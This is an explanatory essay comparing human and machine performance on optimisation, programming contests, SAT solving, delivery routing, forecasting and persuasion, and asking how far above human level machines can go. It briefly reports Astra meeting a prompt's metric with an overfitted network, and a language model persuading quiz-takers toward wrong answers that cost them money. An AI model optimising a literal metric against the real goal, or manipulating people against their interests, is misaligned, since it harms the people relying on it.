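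In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which had learned from known protein structures, predicted the structures of most proteins in a blind test about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. Neither Foldit players nor the 2010 version of Rosetta came close to that accuracy. The 2010 result was sound, but it showed only that players did better than one search method at that time.

In the game Quantum Moves, players drag a trap made of laser light to carry an atom from one place to another as fast as possible without leaving it in the wrong state. Sørensen and colleagues at Aarhus University reported in *Nature* in 2016 that players succeeded where purely numerical optimisation failed. Two years later the physicist Dries Sels showed that the claim had been wrong from the start, because a simple local search starting from a random movement found near-optimal solutions better than any player's.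 Sørensen's group retracted the paper in 2020.

Quantum Moves 2, a more careful sequel to the same game, let players run an optimiser on their own solutions. The players did about as well as the best standard methods running on a computer cluster.

Rosetta was a strong program that specialists had developed over years. The programs in the first Quantum Moves study were not strong, although they included well-known methods. A test that compares people with machines should therefore include simple methods, set up properly, as well as famous ones. Claims that a machine beats people need the same care with the human side of the comparison.

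### Experts with computers

In a heuristic programming contest, people write a program, and the organisers run it on instances the contestants haven't seen. The human baseline is therefore an expert with a computer, a far higher standard than unaided people, whose tours of 24 cities were 11 per cent too long.

In July 2025 an OpenAI model took part in the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform. The task was to steer robots across a 30-by-30 grid in as few moves as possible. According to heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025), contestants had ten hours and identical hardware, and could resubmit as often as every five minutes.

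The model worked without human help and led for much of the contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer known as Psyho who had once worked at OpenAI, then overtook it and won by about 1.81 trillion points to 1.65 trillion, a margin of roughly 9.5 per cent. The model finished second.

The submitted programs ran on identical hardware, which made them comparable, but the effort of writing them was unequal. Psyho had slept very little over three days of contests, and the model needed far more computation than a programmer's own machine could supply.

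### Ranking AI systems against past contestants

*ALE-Bench*, by Imajuku, Horie and colleagues, provides a larger sample than a single final by turning 40 past AtCoder heuristic contests into a benchmark. It reproduces the original contest conditions and calculates where an AI system's program would have finished among the people who entered.

One of the tasks is a delivery problem. The program chooses 50 orders from a large collection on a grid, then finds a short route that starts and ends at a depot and reaches each order's pickup point before its drop-off point. It has two seconds. Even after it has chosen the orders, there are 100!/2⁵⁰, or about 8 × 10¹⁴², valid ways to arrange the 100 stops. (Requiring one pickup to come before its drop-off halves the number of arrangements, and there are 50 such requirements.)

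The researchers tested three agents, all built on the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Agent | Average performance | Position among people | Model cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, a general software agent | 903 | top 82.8% | $3.25 |
| Self-refinement | 1198 | top 54.1% | $11.10 |
| ALE-Agent | 1879 | top 6.8% | $100.33 |

In self-refinement, the model repeatedly revises its own program. ALE-Agent also receives expert advice about standard techniques, such as simulated annealing, and builds a tree of candidate programs, extending the most promising ones first. The same model can rank below most contestants or near the top, depending on how an agent uses it. However, ALE-Agent spent nine times as much as self-refinement, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to its method and how much to its larger budget.

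### AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058

Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, enters its ALE-Agent in live contests with AtCoder's permission. On 14 December 2025 the agent won AtCoder Heuristic Contest 058 against 804 people.

The contest lasted four hours. The task was to plan 500 steps of investment in machines that produce apples, machines that build those machines, and so on. Investing too little in machines that build other machines slows growth, but investing in them for too long leaves too little time to benefit.

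The problem setter expected contestants to choose an overall strategy first, then refine the details by simulated annealing. Changing one purchase at a time rarely leads to a different strategy, because the other purchases still support the old one. ALE-Agent's program could switch strategies because it sometimes rebuilt large parts of the plan at once. It also assigned value to machines that weren't yet running, which made it more likely to invest early.

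The agent made its first submission two hours into the contest, which put it in first place. It then traded the lead with yosupo, the eventual runner-up, before taking the lead for good after about two and a half hours. It made 4,773 calls to two language models, about 20 a minute over the whole contest, and the total cost was about $1,300.

Hiroomi Nochide, who wrote the problem, thought people were still better at the first stage, which requires insight from experiments, and that the agent won through the number of things it tried. That suggests the agent has a large advantage in speed and a smaller one, if any, in judgement. The source of the advantage may not matter to a client who needs a plan within four hours.

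The win was also ALE-Agent's first, and its rating across all its contests would rank 66th among active contestants. Different people win different contests, so finishing first among 804 once is much easier than being better than all of them in general. But the best of 804 people on a given day is a demanding human baseline, and a system that beat it regularly would have to be much better than any one person.

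### The 2026 finals

OpenAI returned to the finals in July 2026. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants in the heuristic division had two days to work on one problem, could not submit overnight, and again had to wait five minutes between submissions. The ranking shown during the contest was provisional. The final ranking was based on how each contestant's last submission performed on new inputs, which protects against programs that do well only on the inputs their writers have been testing. First prize was a million yen, with a further 600,000 for a winner who also beat the AI.

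The organisers picked a problem meant to favour people, but OpenAI's system won easily. Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026) quotes Psyho as saying that the system "completely demolished human competitors". Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match its score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

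The system also won the algorithm division the next day. Problems in that division have exact solutions, and the difficulty is finding a fast enough method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, while the best person scored 4,300. Two of the problems were solved by no one else. The underlying model was comparable to GPT-5.6 and had no internet access.

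| Contest | Time allowed | AI system's place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Tour Finals 2025, heuristic | 10 hours | 2nd | winner about 9.5% ahead |
| Heuristic Contest 058, December 2025 | 4 hours | 1st of 805 | narrow for much of the contest |
| World Tour Finals 2026, heuristic | 2 days | 1st | "at least a few more days" of human work |
| World Tour Finals 2026, algorithm | 7 hours | 1st | 8,300 points to 4,300 |

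### What a score margin measures

The percentage by which one program outscores another depends on the scoring formula. Suppose one program finds a route of 400 km and another finds a route of 420 km, which is 5 per cent longer. If a contest awards 1,000 points minus one point for each kilometre, the scores are 600 and 580, and the winner leads by 3.4 per cent. If it starts from 450 points instead, the scores are 50 and 30, and the winner leads by 67 per cent.

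Many AtCoder contests score each input relative to the best result any contestant achieved on it, so a new entrant can change everyone else's total even if their programs stay the same. Psyho's 9.5 per cent lead in 2025 therefore doesn't mean that Psyho's robots needed 9.5 per cent fewer moves, and it can't be compared with a 9.5 per cent optimality gap on the TSP.

Psyho's estimate for 2026 avoids this problem by measuring the lead in working time. If people had needed three more days after the two they were given, the system would have been at least 2.5 times as fast on this task. But when each improvement takes longer to find than the last, a lead of several days can reflect a difference in quality so small that a client might not notice it.

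A score also cannot measure performance beyond its maximum. OpenAI's system solved every problem in the algorithm division, so it would have earned the same points if the problems had been somewhat harder. Only its solving time shows how difficult they were for it. Problem D took it about three hours, whereas it had usually solved every problem of earlier contests in less than one hour.

In a similar case, Claude models wrote a Sokoban solver over 14 days under Healey's direction (Healey, 2026, *Introducing the World's Strongest Sokoban Solver*). In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares and can easily get them stuck. The puzzle is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem in NP. With ten minutes per level, the new solver solved 18 more of 10,043 levels than Festival, the best earlier solver. The gain was less than 0.2 per cent of the levels, but Festival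 had already solved nearly all of them, so there was little room for improvement. On the levels that other solvers could also solve, the new one was about 3.2 times as fast in total.

### Long-open benchmark instances

In contests, the best possible score usually remains unknown. A solver that also proves a bound on that score gives a much more useful answer.

The standard collection for such work is MIPLIB, a library of *mixed-integer linear programs*. In these, the goal and all the constraints are sums of variables multiplied by fixed numbers, and some of the variables must be whole numbers. The TSP and many scheduling problems fit this form, as does the knapsack problem. For the earlier example with three items and a weight limit of 10, the program is to

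maximise 10a + 7b + 7c, subject to 6a + 5b + 5c ≤ 10,

where a, b and c are each 0 or 1. As before, someone who packs greedily gets 10, and a program that finds the two light items gets 14. This shows that there was headroom of at least 4 above the person, but there could be more.

The program can put an upper limit on how much more value is possible by relaxing the problem and then splitting it, as Concorde does for the TSP. If it allows fractions of items, the best packing is the heavy item and four-fifths of a light one, worth 15.6. All the values are whole numbers, so the optimum is 14 or 15. The program then splits the packings into those with the heavy item, which total 10 because nothing else fits, and those without it, which total at most 14. The optimum is therefore 14, exactly 4 more than the person's total.

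Finding a better solution raises the minimum headroom, and proving a tighter bound on the optimum lowers the maximum. A lead over people or the best human-designed program therefore establishes only the minimum. General limits on approximation don't establish the maximum for a particular instance.

An instance in MIPLIB is *open* if nobody has proved an optimal solution for it. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization* (2026), Rybin selected ten open instances and gave each to a single agent running OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rybin prompted the agent to find and prove the best possible upper and lower bounds by designing an algorithm for that particular problem. The agents wrote heuristics, tree searches and proofs, and used open-source solvers for parts of the work. They ran for 30 minutes on average. Rybin reports that a single agent outperformed all human-designed software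 in finding and proving optimal solutions.

Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves mathematical optimization challenges* (2026) gives the results of a first series of five tests:

| Instance | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| assign1-10-4 | proved optimality | 11 minutes |
| bppc6-06 (packing) | proved optimality | 20 minutes |
| bab3 (vehicle routing) | proved optimality | 34 minutes |
| momentum3 | better solution and tighter bound | 150 minutes |
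| comp12-2idx | no improvement | 150 minutes |

The packing instance is the most informative about headroom. In 2019 the commercial solver Gurobi found a solution with a value of 208 after about 11 hours on 48 processing threads. Astra later proved that 208 was optimal, so there was no headroom above Gurobi because no better solution was possible. On momentum3, Astra did find a better solution, so there was some headroom. Any further improvement can be no larger than the gap between the new solution and the new bound.

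Rybin ran similar tests on three other libraries. In one of them, which contains semidefinite programs, Astra solved all ten selected instances. Semidefinite programs are difficult in practice, but polynomial-time methods can generally solve them to any chosen precision, so these results are little evidence about performance on NP-hard problems. Two weeks before Rybin's post, Anthropic had reported similar results on MIPLIB with 300 agents of Claude Fable 5.2. Rybin takes the newer tests as a sign that one agent working for a short time is enough.

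### Which human effort Astra beat

Gurobi is a general-purpose solver that has to accept any instance, whereas each of these agents designed a method for a single instance. A specialist could do the same by hand, so "superhuman" would be more accurate if specialists had spent a few weeks on the same ten instances. The agents could also search the internet, and in a few cases the literature already contained an optimal solution that the library didn't list.

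People have also not made a long effort to solve every open instance. Local-MIP's *MIPLIB Benchmark Records* lists ten open instances on which one new local-search solver found better solutions than any known before. Since that solver is a conventional program, the old records were not the limit of what people could do with computers.

In 2025 Google DeepMind published new best solutions to 13 open mathematical problems, found by its AI system AlphaEvolve. ZIB, a research institute in Berlin, reports that within weeks a team of researchers wrote new formulations of several of these problems, ran them on the commercial solver FICO Xpress and beat AlphaEvolve's results. One of the problems was to pack circles as efficiently as possible. The earlier records therefore left more room for improvement than AlphaEvolve's results had suggested, and people could achieve some of that improvement with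 an existing solver.

Few comparisons include a person who worked on the same instance with the same aim. Azam's *Fable 5 vs. GPT-5.6 Sol on an NP-Hard Problem* is a small-scale exception. The task is to design a fibre-optic network for real cities, and the human baseline comes from a week Azam once spent writing C++ for it. Claude Fable 5 produced the best solution overall and did so very consistently. One engineer's week of work is a modest baseline, but readers can tell what it consists of.

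Optimising the stated objective also doesn't always mean doing the job well. Rybin gave Astra a neural network with 4.6 million adjustable numbers and asked it to minimise the network's error on a set of training images. The network reached 100 per cent accuracy on those images, so Astra succeeded by the measure in the prompt. But the network was only about 70 per cent accurate on new images, compared with 85 per cent for ordinary training.

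### The 2026 SAT Competition

Programs that solve satisfiability problems have competed in regular contests for more than twenty years. The SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers* disqualifies any program that gives a wrong answer. A program that finds a solution must print it, and in the main track a program that reports that no solution exists must supply a proof that another program can check.

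The PAR-2 score used to rank programs is the total running time, with each unsolved instance counted as twice the time limit. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, an unsolved instance adds 10,000 seconds to the score. A program that saves 500 seconds on each of 276 instances lowers its score by 138,000 seconds, as much as one that solves 23 extra instances in 4,000 seconds each. A program can therefore lead in PAR-2 by solving instances faster, solving more of them, or both.

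SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), from a research group in Karlsruhe whose solver Mallob won the parallel track, gives the results of the regular tracks:

| Track | Cores | Time limit | Solved by winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| Parallel | 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| Cloud | 800 | 200 s | 301 |

The cloud version of Mallob could use 160,000 core-seconds per instance and the parallel version 32,000. If both tracks used the same instances, five times the computation with a fifth of the time limit led to one more solved instance. In the parallel track, Mallob solved 18 more instances than the runner-up, which solved 282 on the same hardware. As in chess, better methods helped at least as much as more computation.

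The 2026 SAT Competition was the first with separate categories for solvers that AI had written or tuned. Under the rules in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, these solvers cannot win the regular prizes, but the best in each track will receive an award. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the parallel AI category for instances that have a solution, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026). Its system used language models to propose changes to a solver's code, tested each version on a computing cluster and kept the improvements.

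机器之心 adds that an AI-tuned solver had to outperform the best conventional one to win an award. The rules on the competition's site don't include this condition for the AI categories. If the organisers applied it, the team's first place means that its solver beat every conventional entry in its group. Otherwise, it shows only that the solver was the best AI entry.

An AI-tuned solver also builds on decades of human work. Its lead over the original solver measures only what the tuning added, not whether AI designs better solvers than people do.

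The choice of baseline matters here as much as it did in Quantum Moves. Sun and coauthors had language models revise the heuristics in a SAT solver and tested the revised solver on 19 sets of instances. It beat MiniSat, a classic solver from the 2000s, on 12 sets, but the much stronger Kissat on only four. The choice of instances matters too. Feng, Sun and colleagues found that much of the reported progress of machine learning on such problems comes from tests on small, artificial instances, and built a benchmark with larger, more realistic instances of eight problems, including routing and scheduling.

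## Does a small human error cap the possible advantage?

In the Adelaide experiment, people's tours of large maps were about 11 per cent longer than the shortest possible tours. If that is their only error, even the most intelligent machine seems to have little room to improve on them.

The arithmetic behind this argument is correct. If the shortest tour has length L and a person's optimality gap is g, the person's tour has length (1 + g)L. No solver can save more than gL, so the largest possible saving, as a share of the person's tour, is

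g/(1 + g).

For a gap of g = 0.11, the largest possible saving, g/(1 + g), is 0.11/1.11, or 9.9 per cent. If the shortest tour is 100 km, a 111 km tour can be shortened by at most 11 km, and even a proof that P = NP wouldn't change that. Applying the formula to an average gap never understates the average possible saving. If half of someone's tours are optimal and half are 22 per cent too long, the average possible saving is 9.0 per cent, below the 9.9 per cent calculated from the average gap.

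The limit applies only to tour length on one list of cities. Extending it to a general limit on machines' advantage would require assuming that people do about as well on other instances and problems, that only the quality of the answer matters, and that the benefit is proportional to that quality.

### Where the instance ends

The possible advantage depends on what counts as the instance. In an invented example, a depot has two vans and two groups of customers, one 10 km to the east and one 10 km to the west. The dispatcher gives each van half of each group. Both drivers go east, return past the depot, go west and come back, which takes 40 km each. Neither driver can do better with the customers on their list, so both have a gap of zero. But a planner who may reassign customers could still halve the total distance, from 80 km to 40 km, by giving each van one whole group, so that each drives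 20 km.

The laboratory maps were also flat, small and visible all at once. When travel between cities of different colours counted double, people's average gap on 50-city maps rose to 20.7 per cent, which allows a saving of 17 per cent. The weakest individual had a gap of 32 per cent, which allows a saving of 24 per cent. One-way streets and delivery deadlines are probably more like the colour rule than a plain map, because a leg that looks short can take a long time.

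### Speed, size and other problems

The 9.9 per cent limit applies only to the quality of a route, measured by its length, and not to the speed or cost of producing it. Suppose a company needs 55,000 routes a day with 120 stops each. At the Adelaide group's pace, one route takes about three and a half minutes to draw, so the work would occupy about 400 people for eight hours every day. A single computer from the 1990s running Lin–Kernighan could produce the routes in roughly an hour, each about 1 per cent longer than the optimum. *Superhuman isn't well specified* separates quality from cost for this reason. A system that spends $10,000 to do a task better than anyone alive is impressive in a different way from one that beats the average person for pennies.

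The possible improvement in quality also grows with the human gap. A gap of 100 per cent would allow a reduction of half, and a gap of 900 per cent a reduction of nine-tenths. When the aim is to maximise something, the improvement can exceed 100 per cent. If someone finds a group of 10 mutual acquaintances in a network where the largest such group has 30, a better solver could triple the result. In the 2016 knapsack experiment, by contrast, a perfect solver could have added less than 3 per cent to the average value.

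*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 essay, cites protein structure prediction as a case with much room for improvement, because accuracy stayed at about 40 per cent until AlphaFold reached about 90. The 40 per cent came from programs that people had designed, so the baseline is specialists with computers. That makes the example stronger, since they had worked on the problem for decades and were still far from the limit.

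### When a small edge is worth a lot

Even where the limit holds, a saving of a few per cent can have a disproportionately large effect. *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that a runner can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that an investor who beats the market by one percentage point a year can become extremely rich. Over 30 years, money grows 7.6-fold at 7 per cent a year and tenfold at 8 per cent, a final sum 32 per cent larger.

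Gwern gives the example of a shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of inefficiency from its planning. Suppose such a company has revenue of $100 million, spends half of it on transport and makes a profit of $4 million. Cutting transport costs by 2 per cent saves $1 million and raises the profit by a quarter.

A small advantage at each step can also add up to a large one when success depends on many steps. If every action carries a 2 per cent chance of a ruinous mistake, a person gets through 40 actions safely 45 per cent of the time. Halving the chance of a mistake raises that to 67 per cent.

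Gwern adds that people differ little in absolute terms, yet these differences help decide who gets into the best universities or becomes rich. One example is that people can repeat between about three and seven digits backwards, though this is imperfect because seven is more than twice three. But universities admit the applicants who rank highest, so a small difference can decide who gets a place. If the range of human ability is narrow, a small improvement can also take a program from below most people to above all of them.

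Small improvements have large effects mainly in contests, in long chains of steps and where gains lead to further gains. But a van that drives 10 per cent less each day drives 10 per cent less over a year, and the saving compounds only if the company reinvests it. If competitors buy the same software, most of the gain may go to customers through lower prices.

### Delivery routes at UPS and Amazon

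UPS's ORION system (On-Road Integrated Optimization and Navigation) gives each of about 55,000 US drivers a route for the day's packages. Holland, Levis and colleagues (2017), in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes*, put the cost of building and deploying it at more than $295 million and the expected saving from better routing at $300 million to $400 million a year. UPS has also reported the saving as about 100 million miles a year, or roughly seven miles per driver per working day.

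The system was expected to repay its cost in about a year, even though it saved only seven miles a day and the money saved was between 0.5 and 0.7 per cent of UPS's 2016 revenue of about $61 billion.

Before ORION, experienced drivers followed familiar sequences, adjusted them by their own judgement, and already had planning software that UPS credited with saving 85 million miles a year. The seven miles are therefore ORION's improvement over experienced drivers who already had software. They don't show how much shorter the routes could have been, because ORION is itself a heuristic and accepts some extra distance to keep routes similar from day to day. In 2021 UPS credited a version that recalculates routes during the day with saving a further two to four miles per driver, so the first version hadn't reached the limit.

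Drivers sometimes deviate from a computed route for good reasons. In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the Last Mile Routing Research Challenge, which released data on thousands of routes that Amazon drivers had driven in five US metropolitan areas. The organisers explained that experienced drivers know which roads are awkward, where they can park and which stops they can conveniently serve together. Entrants had to predict the order in which drivers would visit their stops, which is a different problem from minimising distance alone.

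For example, a route that is 2 km longer might let a driver park once for three buildings instead of three times. At 30 km/h, the extra distance takes four minutes. If each search for parking also takes four minutes, avoiding two searches saves eight, so the longer route is four minutes faster overall.

The winners were William Cook, Stephan Held and Keld Helsgaun. Cook helped develop Concorde, and Helsgaun wrote the improved version of Lin–Kernighan. They kept a fast local search for short tours and added rules extracted from past routes, such as finishing one delivery zone before starting the next. The drivers' knowledge was therefore not a lasting barrier to machines, at least where past routes had recorded it.

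The challenge scored entries on how closely they matched the drivers, so it can't show that every departure from the shortest route saved time. But it does mean that part of a driver's extra distance may not be an error. Comparing routes by distance can therefore overstate a machine's possible advantage on a driver's own list of stops. It can also miss the larger advantage of dividing the stops differently.

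### The argument from irreducible error

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, defend a stronger version of the ceiling view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that machines far surpass people at chess, but they attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. They predict that few real tasks leave as much room to outperform people as chess does. They argue that in many tasks people are already close to the minimum possible error, and that the remaining error comes from chance.

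They name two such tasks, forecasting political events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at either, particularly when those people work in teams with simple automated tools.

This argument is harder to answer than the one about tours, because it doesn't depend on a single measurement of small maps. It can also be stated exactly for forecasting. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has probability q and someone forecasts p, the expected score is

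q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

If an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, a forecaster who says 60 per cent can expect a Brier score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22, where lower is better. The 0.21 is due to chance, and even a perfect forecaster can expect it. Only the 0.01 is the forecaster's own error.

But q depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the events that look 70 per cent likely are an even mixture of two kinds, one with a probability of 95 per cent and the other with a probability of 45 per cent. A forecaster with the information to tell them apart can expect an average score of about 0.15, so part of the error that looked irreducible came from a lack of information.

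Forecasting weakens the claim that speed rarely matters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026), a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen describes how its system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. De Neufville estimates that a language model can do a week of human research in half an hour. When a forecast has a deadline, such a system can gather more information than a person could by then, so its speed can make the forecast more accurate.

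### Is there a human level?

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* accepts that some error is irreducible but finds no reason why the limit should be at the current human level. People differ greatly, and the best in a large population surpass the best in a village. Tools improve the best performance further. At any stage, someone could mistake the best performance so far for the limit. In 1980, for example, professional pundits might have seemed to be the best forecasters, but later research identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records, and teams of them did better still.

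This is a good reason not to assume a ceiling at the human level, but it doesn't show how much room remains. The best human result can be very close to a real limit, as the shortest WeChat tours were. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and may have little room left.

A second dispute concerns the baseline. Narayanan and Kapoor see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it. *AI is not normal technology* objects that this is close to true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the people using it. Comparing AI with people who use it is informative only when the people contribute something. According to the essay, teams of people and chess programs lost their advantage over programs alone around 2013.

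### Forecasting in 2026

Until recently the evidence favoured people. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, superforecasters had a better Brier score (0.081) than the best model (0.101). In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the gap on its benchmark had probably closed.

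Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes this because the institute compared improving AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters made in 2024. The people and machines answered different questions in different years, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in superforecasting, but its objection is sound.

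A series of tournaments on the forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem by giving humans and bots the same live questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A negative score means the bots did worse.

| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
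| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individually, though, four of the ten professionals beat every bot.

These results fit both views, because bots should catch up with people whether or not people are near the limit. The views differ on whether bots should then keep improving. The small change between spring and summer could be the start of a plateau or just noise. According to de Neufville, top forecasters already use AI in their research, so the professionals aren't a fixed standard, and a tie could persist while both sides improve.

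Prediction markets, where people bet on events, offer another test, because their prices combine what many traders know. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) examined ForecastBench questions for which forecasters received the market price. As of 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters tested had scored worse than the price, and none had beaten it after Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The closest were an AI system called Cassi and the median of the superforecasters' forecasts. This suggests that the price is hard to beat, but the analysis could easily miss a small real advantage, because the simplest correction for 527 tests requires a result that chance would produce about once in 10,500 tries, instead of the usual once in 20.

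Some AI developers say they beat the market. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports one founder's claim that an AI turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the exchange Kalshi. Someone betting double or nothing would need about 16 wins in a row to do the same. Such a profit would show that the prices left room for improvement, though a trader can also profit by reacting to news faster than others, without better judgement.

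### Persuasion

Most of the evidence on persuasion doesn't test the prediction. *AI is not normal technology* cites a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4, when it had personal information about its opponents, was usually more persuasive than people in one-to-one debates. But the human debaters were ordinary online participants, and listeners risked nothing by changing their opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor had raised this objection to earlier tests, some of which asked people only whether they believed a claim, or whether they would give a £20 bonus to charity. *AI is not normal technology* also mentions suicides that people have linked to chatbots. Those cases show that the harm can be severe, but they don't show whether AI is more persuasive than a skilled person.

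Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. People took a quiz for money while a person or a language model tried to steer their answers. The human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The model persuaded more often than the humans did, including when it argued for wrong answers, which reduced the quiz-takers' earnings. This is only moderate evidence against the prediction, because the quiz-takers didn't know they were acting against their interests, the stakes were low, and the human persuaders weren't professionals.

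### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor now put more weight on a different limit. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, while clinical trials still take years. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* likewise says that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

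UPS's experience supports this view. The company began modernising its delivery planning in 2003 and finished introducing ORION to its US drivers only in 2016, after a long effort to win over drivers and managers. ORION's shorter routes saved nothing until drivers followed them. But adoption can be slow however much room for improvement there is, so the delay isn't evidence that people were already close to the best possible result.

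Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. Machines currently perform below the human baseline on open-ended tasks, so these results don't show how far above it they could eventually go.

### Finding the ceiling

Anyone with the right software can calculate the best possible performance on some tasks, but on others researchers can only narrow the range in which it could fall or look for signs that improvement is still possible.

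| Task | Best possible result | How to measure the room above people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TSP maps, small knapsacks, chess positions with up to seven pieces | Known exactly | Compare people with the optimum |
| Large instances without a proven optimum | Between the best solution found and a proven bound | Find better solutions and tighter bounds |
| Forecasting | Unknown, and dependent on the information available | Test whether more information, analysis or pooling still reduces error |
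| Full games of chess and Go | Unknown | Use handicaps and solved positions |
| Persuasion, open-ended research | Unknown, with no agreed measure | Agree on a measure, then compare systems with trained people |

Averaging forecasts is a particularly easy way to test whether forecasters have reached the limit of accuracy. If two people forecast 60 and 80 per cent for events whose true probability is 70, their average is exactly right although neither forecast is. Whenever the average of several top forecasters reliably beats each of them, none had reached the limit. If it doesn't, they may still be short of the limit, because forecasters who share a mistake gain nothing by averaging. The test also needs good forecasters. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far worse than the ten best.

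Tests of forecasting also need questions whose answers nobody knows yet. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on claims of superiority based on questions that were already resolved, because information about the outcome can leak into an AI system's research.

To test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about persuasion fairly, researchers would offer people a substantial sum to refuse a request, tell them plainly that agreeing would cost them the money, and randomly assign them to a professional persuader or an AI system. The researchers could then compare the two by how much money people gave up. The comparison would show only which persuader did better, because nobody knows how much the best possible persuader could get.
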